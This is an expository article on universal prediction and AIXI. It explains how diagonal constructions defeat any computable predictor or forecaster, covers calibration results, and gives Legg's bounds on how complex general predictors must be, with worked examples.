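# Diagonal constructions against predictors and agents, and the limits of universal optimality

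## Predictors, environments and the agent AIXI

The theory of universal prediction studies whether one method can predict well in any computable world, meaning any world that some program could generate. Its extension to agents studies whether one method can act well in any such world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that comes close to achieving this for prediction, and from 2000 onwards Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions as well as making forecasts. There are also negative results about both prediction and action. Several of them use a diagonal construction, a proof that runs a given method and builds a case in which whatever the method does is wrong.

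The problem of induction, which motivates the mathematics, is the question of what justifies conclusions about things not yet observed. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an established Bayesian view that this question has no universal answer. On this view, a reasoner has to start from a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to hypotheses, and every prior suits some circumstances and fails in others. Solomonoff's proposal is meant to achieve more than this view allows by taking as its hypotheses everything that a program can produce.

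### Sequences and predictors

The simplest setting has no actions. A source emits bits one at a time, and a method guesses each bit before it appears. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can rephrase any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, as continuing a sequence.

A computable sequence is an infinite string of bits that some program prints one bit at a time. The alternating sequence 010101… is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. Most infinite sequences are not, since there are countably many programs but uncountably many sequences. A standard example of an uncomputable sequence is the halting sequence, whose nth bit records whether the nth program ever stops.

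A predictor is a rule that takes the bits seen so far and returns either a guess at the next bit (a deterministic predictor) or a probability for it (a probabilistic one). In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) works with computable deterministic predictors, which are programs that return a bit for every finite string. He gives them unlimited time, memory and data.

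Legg's definition of success is also generous. A predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. After some point every guess must be right, though nobody needs to know when that point has come. A predictor that always answers 0 therefore learns every sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if a billion irregular bits come first. A probabilistic predictor learns a sequence if the probability it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1.

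### Program length and the reference machine

The theory uses program length to measure how hard a sequence is. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal machine can run every program. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines universality more exactly: for every Turing machine T, some prefix makes the universal machine treat whatever follows as T would. The reference machine is a universal machine fixed for measuring program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near one million, since hardly any strings of that length have a much shorter description.

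K depends on the choice of reference machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of the prefix with which U imitates V. Put that prefix in front of V's shortest program for x, and the result is a program for x on U. Hence

Kᵤ(x) ≤ Kᵥ(x) + c for every x.

The same argument runs in the other direction with another constant. Neither constant depends on x.

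The constants in the invariance theorem can be very large. Given an ordinary universal machine U and any number m, we can build a machine V that first counts the ones at the start of its program. If V reads a zero before it has counted m ones, it prints the ones it has counted and then zeros forever. If it reaches m ones, it runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal because it can imitate any machine when given m ones followed by U's prefix for that machine. The shortest program for the sequence 000… on V is a single bit. The shortest program for 111… might be a dozen bits long on U, but it is m bits longer on V, and m can be a million or a trillion. The theorem still holds, with m as its constant.

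How much the choice of machine matters depends on whether it is made before or after the sequence is fixed. Sterkenburg notes that for two machines chosen in advance, the complexities per bit converge as a sequence grows longer. If the machines are chosen after the sequence, the difference between their complexities can be "literally anything".

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's idea is to let every program vote on the next bit, with a vote that halves for each extra bit of program length. The weight of a finite string x is

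M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p, and where a program that merely adds unneeded bits to one already in the sum does not count again. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reading of the formula: M(x) is the probability that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when its input is a series of fair coin flips. This weighting is Solomonoff's prior. To predict, one compares M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of the two possible continuations.

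Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs agree with the bits seen so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next, and the other two are 12 bits long and output 1 next. Their weights are 4/4096, 1/4096 and 1/4096, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of two thirds. The shorter program gets more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but the longer ones stay in the sum until the data contradict them.

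Some programs stop printing after a few bits, so M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x). An assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

If the predictor always guesses the bit with the greater weight, it makes at most K errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. The total weight starts at no more than 1. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the wrong bit had at least as much weight as the right one. The shortest program for the sequence always matches the data, so the remaining weight never falls below that program's weight of 2^(−K). The weight can therefore halve at most K times.

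This guarantee is strong, but the rigged machine V shows how much it depends on the reference machine. A predictor built on V and shown the sequence 111… guesses 0 and is wrong m times in a row, because after any number of ones below m, more than half of the remaining weight sits on programs that print a zero next. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the general point that on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that the predictor will make fewer than m errors. A bad choice of machine delays successful prediction but does not prevent it. After its m errors, the predictor built on V behaves as if it had been built on U, and its remaining errors are at most the complexity of 111… on U.

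The guarantee also puts no limit on when the errors occur. Leike points out that the probability given to the correct bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The predictor is also not computable, only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but one never knows when they are close.

### Agents and environments

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts on its environment, and its actions can change what it later observes. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

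A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An agent is its policy, since nothing else about it matters to the theory. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. Sequence prediction is a special case in which the action is a guess at the next bit, the observation is that bit, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The guesses do not affect the sequence in this case, but in general actions do affect the environment. Some environments contain traps, which are parts that the agent cannot leave once it enters them.

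An endless stream of rewards may have an infinite sum, so the theory discounts. It fixes non-negative weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … with a finite total and defines the value of a policy in an environment as the expected size of

(γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards. Dividing by the total keeps the value between 0 and 1. With geometric discounting each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, the first step accounts for a tenth of the total and the first 44 steps for all but one per cent of it. The value from a later history is the same quantity, computed over the steps that remain.

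When the environment is known, finding the best policy is a planning problem. Leike and Hutter assume finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, so each environment has a policy that attains the highest possible value. The problem is harder when the agent does not know which environment it is in.

### AIXI

Hutter's answer carries Solomonoff's weighting over to environments. The class in question contains every computable environment, and also environments that may stop responding at some point, the counterpart of programs that fall silent. A universal prior gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so that environments with short descriptions weigh most. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

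ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

which behaves as a single environment: the probability that ξ gives to a series of observations and rewards, for given actions, is the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual environments give to it. AIXI is a policy that maximises value in ξ. There is one AIXI for each universal prior, apart from ties between equally good actions.

At the start, the value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the component environments. As the history grows, the weights shift towards the environments that gave that history higher probability, and the weight of any environment that gave it probability zero drops to zero.

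A mixture of two environments shows how this works. The agent can go left or right, and the discount fraction is 0.9. In environment A, going left always gives a reward of 1 and going right always gives 0. In environment B, going right gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent has never gone left, and going left once leads to a trap where every reward is 0.

If the agent starts by going left, it should keep going left, which earns a value of 1 in A and 0 in B. If it starts by going right, it can tell from the first reward whether it is in A or B. In B it keeps going right and earns 1, while in A it switches to left after losing the first step and earns 0.9.

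| First action | Value in A | Value in B | Mixture with weight 0.75 on A | Mixture with weight 0.95 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.905 |

With weight 0.75 on A, going right has the higher expected value under the mixture, even though A is three times as probable as B, because going right loses only a tenth of the value in A, while going left loses all of it in B. Going left becomes better once the weight of A exceeds 10/11. An agent that gives A a weight of 0.95 therefore goes left, and if it is in B, it gets a value of zero. It learns of its mistake from the first reward but can do nothing to correct it.

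On the rigged machine V, a bad weighting caused Solomonoff's predictor to make m errors before it recovered. An agent with a bad weighting may not recover, because its first action can settle the outcome. The agent's experience also does not always correct its weighting. Leike and Hutter observe that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not the value of actions it does not try.

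*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent in an unknown computable environment, but concedes that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. The article also calls AIXI limit-computable. Leike later proved that it is not, although there are limit-computable policies whose value in the mixture is arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning because its hypotheses are arguably the most general environments there are.

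### The order of the quantifiers

The opening question asks whether one method can succeed in every computable world. Answering no means that for every method there is a world in which it fails. The claim that there is one world in which every method fails is different and much stronger. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, every hand loses to another, but no hand beats all the others.

Legg's short proofs show that for any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. They also show that no computable sequence defeats every computable predictor, because each such sequence has a computable predictor that never errs on it. This predictor counts the bits it has seen, runs a program that generates the sequence until it has produced one more bit than that, and returns the last bit. It is only slightly longer than the program it runs.

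An environment that gives reward 0 whatever happens is bad for every agent in the sense that all of them do poorly there, but it doesn't show which agents are better, since none could have done better there. It is more useful to compare a policy's value with the highest value that any policy attains in the same environment. By this measure, no environment is bad for every agent, because every environment has an optimal policy. In the two-action example, the best policy for A goes left at once and the best policy for B never does, so no policy is optimal in both.

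## How to build a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong

Take any computable predictor p that returns a bit for every finite string. Run p on the empty string, before any bit has appeared, and write down the opposite of its answer. Run p on that one bit, and write the opposite of its answer as the second bit. Then run p on the first two bits, and carry on in this way forever. In symbols, the sequence ω = x₁x₂x₃… satisfies

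x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), and xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ) for every n.

Every prediction is wrong, since the next bit is by definition the one that p did not predict. The sequence is computable because these instructions are a program. The program relies on p always returning a prediction. If p ran forever on some input, the program would print no bits after that point.

The sequence is also at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Let p* be the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, so that its length is K(p). A program for ω needs p* and a fixed piece of code that feeds the bits back into p* and flips its answers. If that code takes up c bits, then

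K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

and c is the same for every predictor. This is Lemma 3.3 in Legg's paper, which goes on to derive from it how complex a general predictor has to be. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, add that flipping a bit costs almost nothing, so the argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time or memory.

As an example, let the predictor choose whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

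| Bits so far | Prediction | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none (tie) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 (tie) | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 (tie) | 0 | 1 |

The result is 101010…, on which the majority rule is wrong every time, although guessing by coin flip would be right about half the time. The sequence isn't inherently hard to predict, since a predictor that starts with 1 and then always predicts the opposite of the last bit makes no errors on it. Applied to this alternating predictor, the construction gives 000…, which the majority rule predicts perfectly.

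Any repair to the majority rule produces a new predictor, and the construction applies to that predictor too. For example, the repaired rule could continue the pattern 101010… as long as the bits so far match its start, and otherwise follow the majority. This rule gets 101010… right, but the construction now outputs 01 followed by 101010…, and the rule is wrong on every bit of that sequence.

### Predictions in the form of probabilities

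The construction also works against a predictor that outputs probabilities instead of a single bit. The predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of the two bits gets a probability of at most one half. In Sterkenburg's version, the program writes such a bit at every step. The probability given to the actual next bit therefore never rises above one half, so it cannot tend to 1, and the predictor does not learn the sequence.

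Log loss measures how badly the predictor does. If the predictor assigns probability q to the bit that occurs, its loss at that step is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 when q is 1, 1 when q is one half and 2 when q is one quarter. On the constructed sequence, its loss is at least one bit at every step, so its total loss after 1,000 steps is at least 1,000 bits. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to both bits would have a total loss of exactly 1,000 bits. A predictor that runs the program for the sequence and assigns probability 1 to each correct bit would have a total loss of zero.

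For example, Laplace's rule of succession assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 after n bits containing k ones. If the construction writes a 1 whenever the probabilities are equal, it again produces 101010…, and the rule assigns the successive bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Its total loss after 1,000 steps is about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits it would lose by assigning every bit a probability of 1/2.

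The probabilities in Laplace's rule are fractions, so a program can compare them with one half exactly, but this is not true of computable probabilities in general. Under the standard definition, given in *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), a real number is computable if some program returns, for any s, a fraction within 2^(−s) of it. Suppose the probability of a 1 is exactly one half. However accurate the fraction is, the true value might still lie slightly above or below one half. Either bit would do in this case, but a program that had to complete the comparison before choosing a bit would run forever.

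The program solves this by computing, at step t, a fraction a that is within 2^(−t−2) of the predictor's probability for 1. It writes 1 if a is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's probability for the written bit may exceed one half, but by no more than 2^(−t−2). The loss at each step can therefore fall slightly short of one bit, but these shortfalls add up to less than one bit over the infinite sequence. After 1,000 steps, the predictor's total loss is more than 999 bits.

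### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in a 1963 paper, in a volume on Rudolf Carnap's work, where he offered a mathematical proof that Carnap's project of developing an inductive logic could not succeed. Carnap wanted a confirmation function that would measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. He thought of its values as the degrees of belief that a perfectly rational person would have.

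Sterkenburg reconstructs the proof from two conditions. The first is that the method must eventually detect any computable pattern. If a computable hypothesis is true, the confirmation that the next case will agree with it must tend to 1 as agreeing cases accumulate. Putnam argued that our actual methods of inquiry would eventually find any such pattern, so a faithful reconstruction of them should too. The second condition, in the simplified form that later authors use, is that the method must be computable. Given any computable method, the construction produces a computable pattern whose next case never gets a confirmation above one half, so the method fails the first condition.

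Putnam's own second condition was weaker. It required that, for a property such as being red, one could compute at any point how many more red cases would raise the confirmation that the next case is red above one half. This is still enough for a diagonal construction. One builds the sequence by adding that many red cases and then one that is not red, computing the new number, and repeating. The method favours red just before each non-red case added this way, so it is wrong infinitely often.

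Putnam thought that another method could learn every computable pattern, which Carnap's could not. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment the method accepts the earliest proposal that agrees with the data so far. If someone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and never give it up. But this guarantee covers every computable pattern only if someone eventually proposes every computable hypothesis, and no program can list them all. If one could, flipping the first bit of the first sequence on the list, the second bit of the second, and so on, would give a computable sequence that is missing from the list.

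Putnam's method therefore needs proposals from outside, and no program could supply all of them. Kevin Kelly and colleagues asked why Carnap's methods should not get the same help. Sterkenburg agrees and adds that a Bayesian method also learns any true computable hypothesis that somebody has put into its starting class. On this reading, Putnam's proof applies to every fixed method and gives no special reason to reject Carnap's. It leaves a choice between two uncomfortable views, either that science cannot discover some computable patterns or that science is not a computable process.

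Carnap replied that he found the computability condition fairly plausible and would give up the other condition. He described a case in which a true hypothesis is never accepted because, at every point, some simpler hypothesis fits the data equally well. Sterkenburg points out that no prior can express this order of simplicity if it gives the true hypothesis positive probability, because infinitely many rivals would each need at least as much probability. Solomonoff's predictor instead violates the computability condition.

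Legg and colleagues trace Legg's definition of learning to a separate source, Janis Barzdin's 1972 work on next-value prediction, and connect it with E. Mark Gold's 1967 theory of identification in the limit. Gold's learner sees examples from an unknown language and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct description, even if it never detects that they have settled.

### Forecasts that cannot be calibrated everywhere

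Statisticians came to the same construction through weather forecasting. One dry day does not prove a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain wrong, but a long record of such forecasts can be criticised. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, judged forecasters by their calibration: it should have rained on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecast was close to 70 per cent, and likewise for every other value. He proved that a forecaster who starts from a prior and updates it by the rules of probability must assign probability one, under that prior, to being calibrated. He doubted that any prior would be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out.

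*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives a one-page construction that prevents a forecaster from being calibrated. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, it rains with probability x + ½ if x is at most one half, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. If the forecast is 30 per cent, the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and if the forecast is 70 per cent, the chance is 30 per cent. The probability of rain never equals the forecast, so no forecast that the forecaster keeps repeating can match the frequency of rain.

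Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* also credits Oakes and Dawid with a version that doesn't involve chance, in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast probability of rain is below 50 per cent. The forecast is therefore too low by more than 50 percentage points on every rainy day and too high by at least 50 points on every dry day. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and within it the average forecast always differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

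A forecaster can be calibrated without predicting well. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on the sequence 101010…, where 1 means rain. One predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, while the other gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days.

Dawid later used a stricter test, which also requires calibration on every set of days that a computable rule selects using the past record. The second forecaster fails this test under the rule "take the odd-numbered days", since it rains on all of them. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid showed that any two forecasters who pass the strict test on the same sequence must agree in the long run, and he treated the values they agree on as objectively correct. In a comment on Oakes's paper, he wrote that a single algorithm that always found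 these values would essentially solve the problem of induction. No such algorithm exists, because for any candidate the construction produces a computable sequence on which each correct forecast is 0 or 1 and the candidate never comes close to it.

### Forecasters that toss coins

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) gets around the negative result about simple calibration by letting the forecaster randomise. It describes forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence and the forecaster picks an algorithm. Nature wins against any deterministic algorithm, but a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

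The result depends on the order of moves. In each round of the game in V'yugin (2008), *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, the forecaster announces a probability distribution over possible forecasts, an adversary then fixes the weather, and finally a random draw selects the actual forecast. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up as one in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. An adversary who saw the selected forecast before choosing the weather could still make it rain exactly when the forecast was below one half, so randomising would not help the forecaster.

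Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of rain. An adversary who cannot see the toss cannot make it rain on the 49 per cent days and keep the 51 per cent days dry, so in the long run both groups will have about the same share of rainy days. If that share is close to one half, both forecasts are nearly right, and if it drifts away, the forecaster can move both forecasts towards it. V'yugin notes a result by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster that very little randomness is enough. The forecaster can compute a forecast deterministically and then round it at random to a nearby value.

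V'yugin's theorem limits this success. Suppose the forecaster always draws from values that are at least some fixed distance Δ apart. The adversary looks at the announced distribution and makes the day dry if the forecast chance of rain is more likely than not to be at least one half, and rainy otherwise. This applies the earlier construction to the distribution instead of the forecast. The calibration error keeps rising back to Δ/4 or nearly Δ/4, so with forecasts in whole percentage points it cannot settle below a quarter of a percentage point. To make the error vanish, the forecaster has to keep reducing the spacing between values indefinitely.

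Randomising its guesses can keep a predictor calibrated, but it doesn't make the predictor accurate on every sequence. If a program uses coin tosses to guess each bit, an adversary that sees each guess before writing the bit can make every guess wrong. Even if the sequence has to be fixed before the coins are tossed, one can still compute a sequence that the program predicts badly from the program alone. As Legg explains, simulating the program for long enough gives the probability of each guess to any desired accuracy, and the construction then writes the bit that the program is less likely to guess. The program is then right at most about half the time, which is no better than guessing blindly.

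The same holds for log loss. If the forecast is random, its expected loss is at least the loss of the average forecast, because the negative logarithm is convex. So if the sequence always takes a bit whose average forecast probability is at most one half, the predictor's expected loss is at least one bit per step. Calibration is achievable on every sequence because uninformative forecasts can satisfy it, such as a forecast of 50 per cent every day while the weather alternates.

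### Sequences that defeat every computable predictor

Each construction so far builds a sequence against one given predictor. A single sequence that defeats all computable predictors must be incomputable, because every computable sequence has a computable predictor that never errs on it. Conversely, every incomputable sequence defeats every computable deterministic predictor in Legg's sense, where a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Otherwise, a program could compute the sequence by storing the bits up to the predictor's last error and printing its predictions from there on.

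The halting sequence, which records which programs stop, is therefore an example. Every computable predictor makes infinitely many errors on it.

A predictor can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. Suppose a sequence has the bits of the halting sequence at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. This sequence is also incomputable, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes at most ten errors in the first thousand bits. No sequence can make every predictor wrong at every step, because a predictor that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 cannot both be wrong about the same bit.

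In an endless series of fair coin tosses, with probability 1, every computable rule for guessing the next bit is right only half of the time in the long run. This holds for all such rules at once because there are only countably many. But a forecaster who always says 50 per cent does not fail on these tosses, since that forecast is calibrated.

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails even simple calibration. The proof in Belot's paper suggests how to build one. The construction goes through a list of all computable forecasters, returning to each one infinitely often. During a forecaster's turn, the next term of the sequence is 1 when its forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The turn lasts until, over the whole record so far, its forecasts are off by at least 25 percentage points on average, either on the days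 when they were below one half or on the remaining days. Its error may shrink during the other forecasters' turns, but it returns to that level infinitely often, so it never settles at zero. No program can produce the list. If one could, the resulting sequence would be computable, and the forecaster that predicts it perfectly would be on the list.

An ordinary computer with a source of random bits can also generate sequences that no computable forecasting system can predict. Legg reports a theorem of V'yugin's that an efficient randomised procedure does this with high probability.

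Schervish concluded that failure of calibration is as normal as success. Dawid disagreed, because any forecaster who works from a computable prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which all computable forecasters fail. Belot answered that this set is typical in the topological sense. If two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite string of any length, the second player can make every computable forecaster fail on the result, whatever the first player does. In topology, a set counts as typical if the second player can always force the sequence into it.

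Both theorems are correct, but they concern different things. Dawid's result implies that a computable chance process, such as a coin or a die with computable odds, will almost certainly never produce a sequence of this kind. Belot's result doesn't establish how likely anyone is to encounter such a sequence, but it does create a difficulty for the view that rationality requires working from a prior, since forecasters who do so are certain of being calibrated although each of them fails on typical sequences. Dawid's reassurance also depends on the source of the data being computable. Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computational limits that bind statisticians.

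## How complex a general predictor must be, and what can be proved about it

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but a predictor might still learn all the simple ones. Legg next looks for a predictor that learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n, for a chosen number n. There are at most 2^(n+1) − 1 of these sequences, because that is the number of programs of n bits or fewer. With n = 1,000, the class contains every sequence that a program of at most 125 bytes (about two lines of ordinary text) can print.

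Such predictors exist for every n, and the shortest is about n bits long. But when n is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular program is such a predictor.

### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

A predictor cannot simply run every program of up to n bits, discard the ones whose output disagrees with the data, and copy the next bit from a program that is left, because some programs print a few bits and then keep running without printing any more. If the predictor waits for the next bit from such a program, it will wait forever, but if it stops waiting after a fixed time, it may discard the right program for being slow. No program can tell in every case whether another program will print its next bit, since that would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program ever stops.

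The predictor in Legg's Lemma 4.2 gets around this by storing one number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. After k bits have appeared, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits. It then looks for one of these h outputs that begins with the k bits seen so far, and uses the next bit of that output as its prediction. If two outputs match the data but continue differently, it uses the program that comes first in a fixed order. If none matches, it predicts a fixed bit, such as 0.

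The wait always ends, because at least h programs eventually print k + 1 bits. When k is small, the first h programs to do so may include one that later stops printing, which excludes a slower program. But there are only finitely many programs, so once k is large enough, only those that never stop printing can be among the h. After enough further bits, the data contradict every one of these programs whose output differs from the true sequence, and every prediction from then on is correct.

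Suppose there were only five programs. Program A prints 000000…, B prints 010101… and C prints 011011…, and none of them stops. Program D prints 01011 and stops, and E prints nothing. The predictor stores h = 3, and the data come from B. After 0101 appears, the predictor waits until three programs have printed five bits. If B is slow, these may be A, C and D. Only D's output begins with 0101, so the predictor copies D's fifth bit, which is 1, and is wrong. For the sixth bit, it waits until three programs have printed six bits. D never will, so the predictor must wait for B, and it makes no more errors.

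A list of which programs never stop would need one bit per program, or 2^(n+1) − 1 bits in all. The number h takes only about n + 1 bits, plus roughly 2 log₂ n bits to mark where it ends. For n = 500, h takes about 519 bits, while the list would take more than 10^150. The rest of the predictor is a fixed piece of code.

The lemma shows that the right h exists but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. One could write a version of the predictor for every possible value of h, and one version would be right. If the value is too high, the predictor eventually gets stuck waiting for output from a program that has stopped producing any, and makes no more predictions. If the value is too low, the predictor always produces a prediction, but it may never take a slow program into account.

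### Why a much shorter predictor cannot do this

Legg's Theorem 4.3 shows that this predictor is close to the minimum length. Take any predictor p that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The bit-flipping construction gives a sequence that p does not learn, with a complexity of at most K(p) + c for a fixed constant c. This sequence must therefore have a complexity above n. Hence K(p) + c > n, or

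K(p) > n − c.

If c is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 9,900 bits.

The theorem also explains why h is so hard to obtain. If a program could compute h from n, the predictor could store n instead of h and compute h from it. Storing n takes little more than log₂ n bits, so for large n this predictor would be far shorter than n bits, which Theorem 4.3 rules out.

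### Prediction complexity

A sequence can be easy to learn even if only a long program can print it. Legg defines the prediction complexity of a sequence, written K̇, as the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it changes by at most a constant when the reference machine changes. His Lemma 3.1 shows that it is never much greater than the Kolmogorov complexity, because a little extra code turns any program that prints a sequence into a predictor for it.

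It can be much smaller. In Lemma 3.2, the predictor that always answers 0 learns a long random string followed by endless zeros.

K̇ can be low even when a sequence stays complex after any irregular start is removed. Legg shows this with a random string that repeats forever. However many bits one removes from the front, what remains still contains the whole string, so its complexity stays high. Yet one short predictor learns every such sequence. It checks whether the bits so far consist of *a* arbitrary bits followed by repetitions of a block of *b* bits, trying small values of *a* and *b* first, and continues the first pattern that fits. The data eventually rule out every pattern that would keep giving wrong predictions. The predictor doesn't have to store the random string because it reads the string from the data.

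| Sequence | Kolmogorov complexity | Prediction complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 000… | small | small |
| A million random bits, then 000… | about a million | small |
| A million random bits, repeated forever | about a million | small |
| The sequence from Theorem 6.1 with n = 1,000,000 | about a million | about a million |

### Single sequences that only complex predictors learn

Theorem 4.3 implies that every short predictor fails on some fairly simple sequence, but different predictors might fail on different sequences. By Legg's Theorem 6.1, for every n there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns, and its complexity is at most n + O(log n).

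The proof starts with a meta-predictor, which at each step copies the short predictor that has made the fewest errors so far. It must identify which programs shorter than n bits are predictors, meaning that they return a bit for every finite string. It again stores a count, this time the number of such predictors. After k bits have appeared, it runs every program shorter than n bits on every string of up to k bits, until that many programs have returned a bit for all of these strings. Some of these programs may not be predictors, because they would run forever on a longer string, but once k is large enough, only predictors remain. The meta-predictor then counts the errors each one would have made on the data so far and copies the prediction of the one with the fewest.

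Applying the bit-flipping construction to the meta-predictor forces every short predictor to make infinitely many errors. At every step, the short predictor being copied is wrong, so its error count rises by one. If some short predictor made only finitely many errors, then after its last error the counts of the others would eventually rise past its count. The meta-predictor would then copy it, and the construction would make it wrong again, which is a contradiction.

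For example, let the short predictors be "always 0", "always 1" and "the opposite of the last bit, starting with 1". In a tie, the meta-predictor copies whichever tied predictor comes first in this list.

| Predictor copied | Its prediction | Bit written | Errors of "always 0" | Errors of "always 1" | Errors of "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
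| opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| always 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| opposite | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| opposite | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| always 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The result is 10011001…, which repeats the four bits 1001. The meta-predictor is wrong all eight times, while the predictors it copies make only three or four errors each. A predictor that repeats the bit from four places back would soon learn this sequence. In the theorem, no predictor shorter than n bits can learn the sequence, because the meta-predictor already copies every predictor that short.

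A short predictor could fail to learn the sequence and still be right almost all the time. If there are m short predictors, the construction ensures only that each of them eventually makes at least one error in every m steps on average. When n is 1,000, m can have hundreds of digits.

The meta-predictor consists of fixed code and a count below 2^n, so its length is at most n + O(log n), and the sequence is only slightly more complex than that. Legg observes that a predictor for such a sequence must contain information that it could not get by observing the sequence. A predictor can learn the random string that repeats forever by observing it, but the sequence in Theorem 6.1 depends on which programs are predictors, and a short predictor cannot recover this from the bits.

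### Why the hard sequences are slow to compute

Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that these hard sequences are all slow to compute. It describes one short predictor that learns every sequence that can be computed quickly, meaning that some program prints the nth bit after fewer than 2^n steps in total for all large enough n.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output begins with those n bits and has at least one more. It picks the first of these, with shorter programs ordered before longer ones, and predicts the next bit of its output. Each run has a time limit, so the predictor always finishes and needs no stored count.

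To see why it works, let q be the first program that prints the true sequence fast enough. Only finitely many programs come before q, and those that don't print the true sequence eventually contradict the data or fail to print enough bits. An earlier program may print the true sequence but sometimes miss the time limit. Whenever it meets the limit, its next bit is correct. So after some point, all predictions are correct.

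The predictor tries longer programs as more data arrive, so there is no limit on the complexity of the sequences it can learn. It can eventually learn a sequence whose shortest program is a billion bits long, provided that program is fast. But the predictor is far too slow to use in practice. After 100 bits, running all the programs to their limits would take about 2^202 (6 × 10^60) steps for a single prediction.

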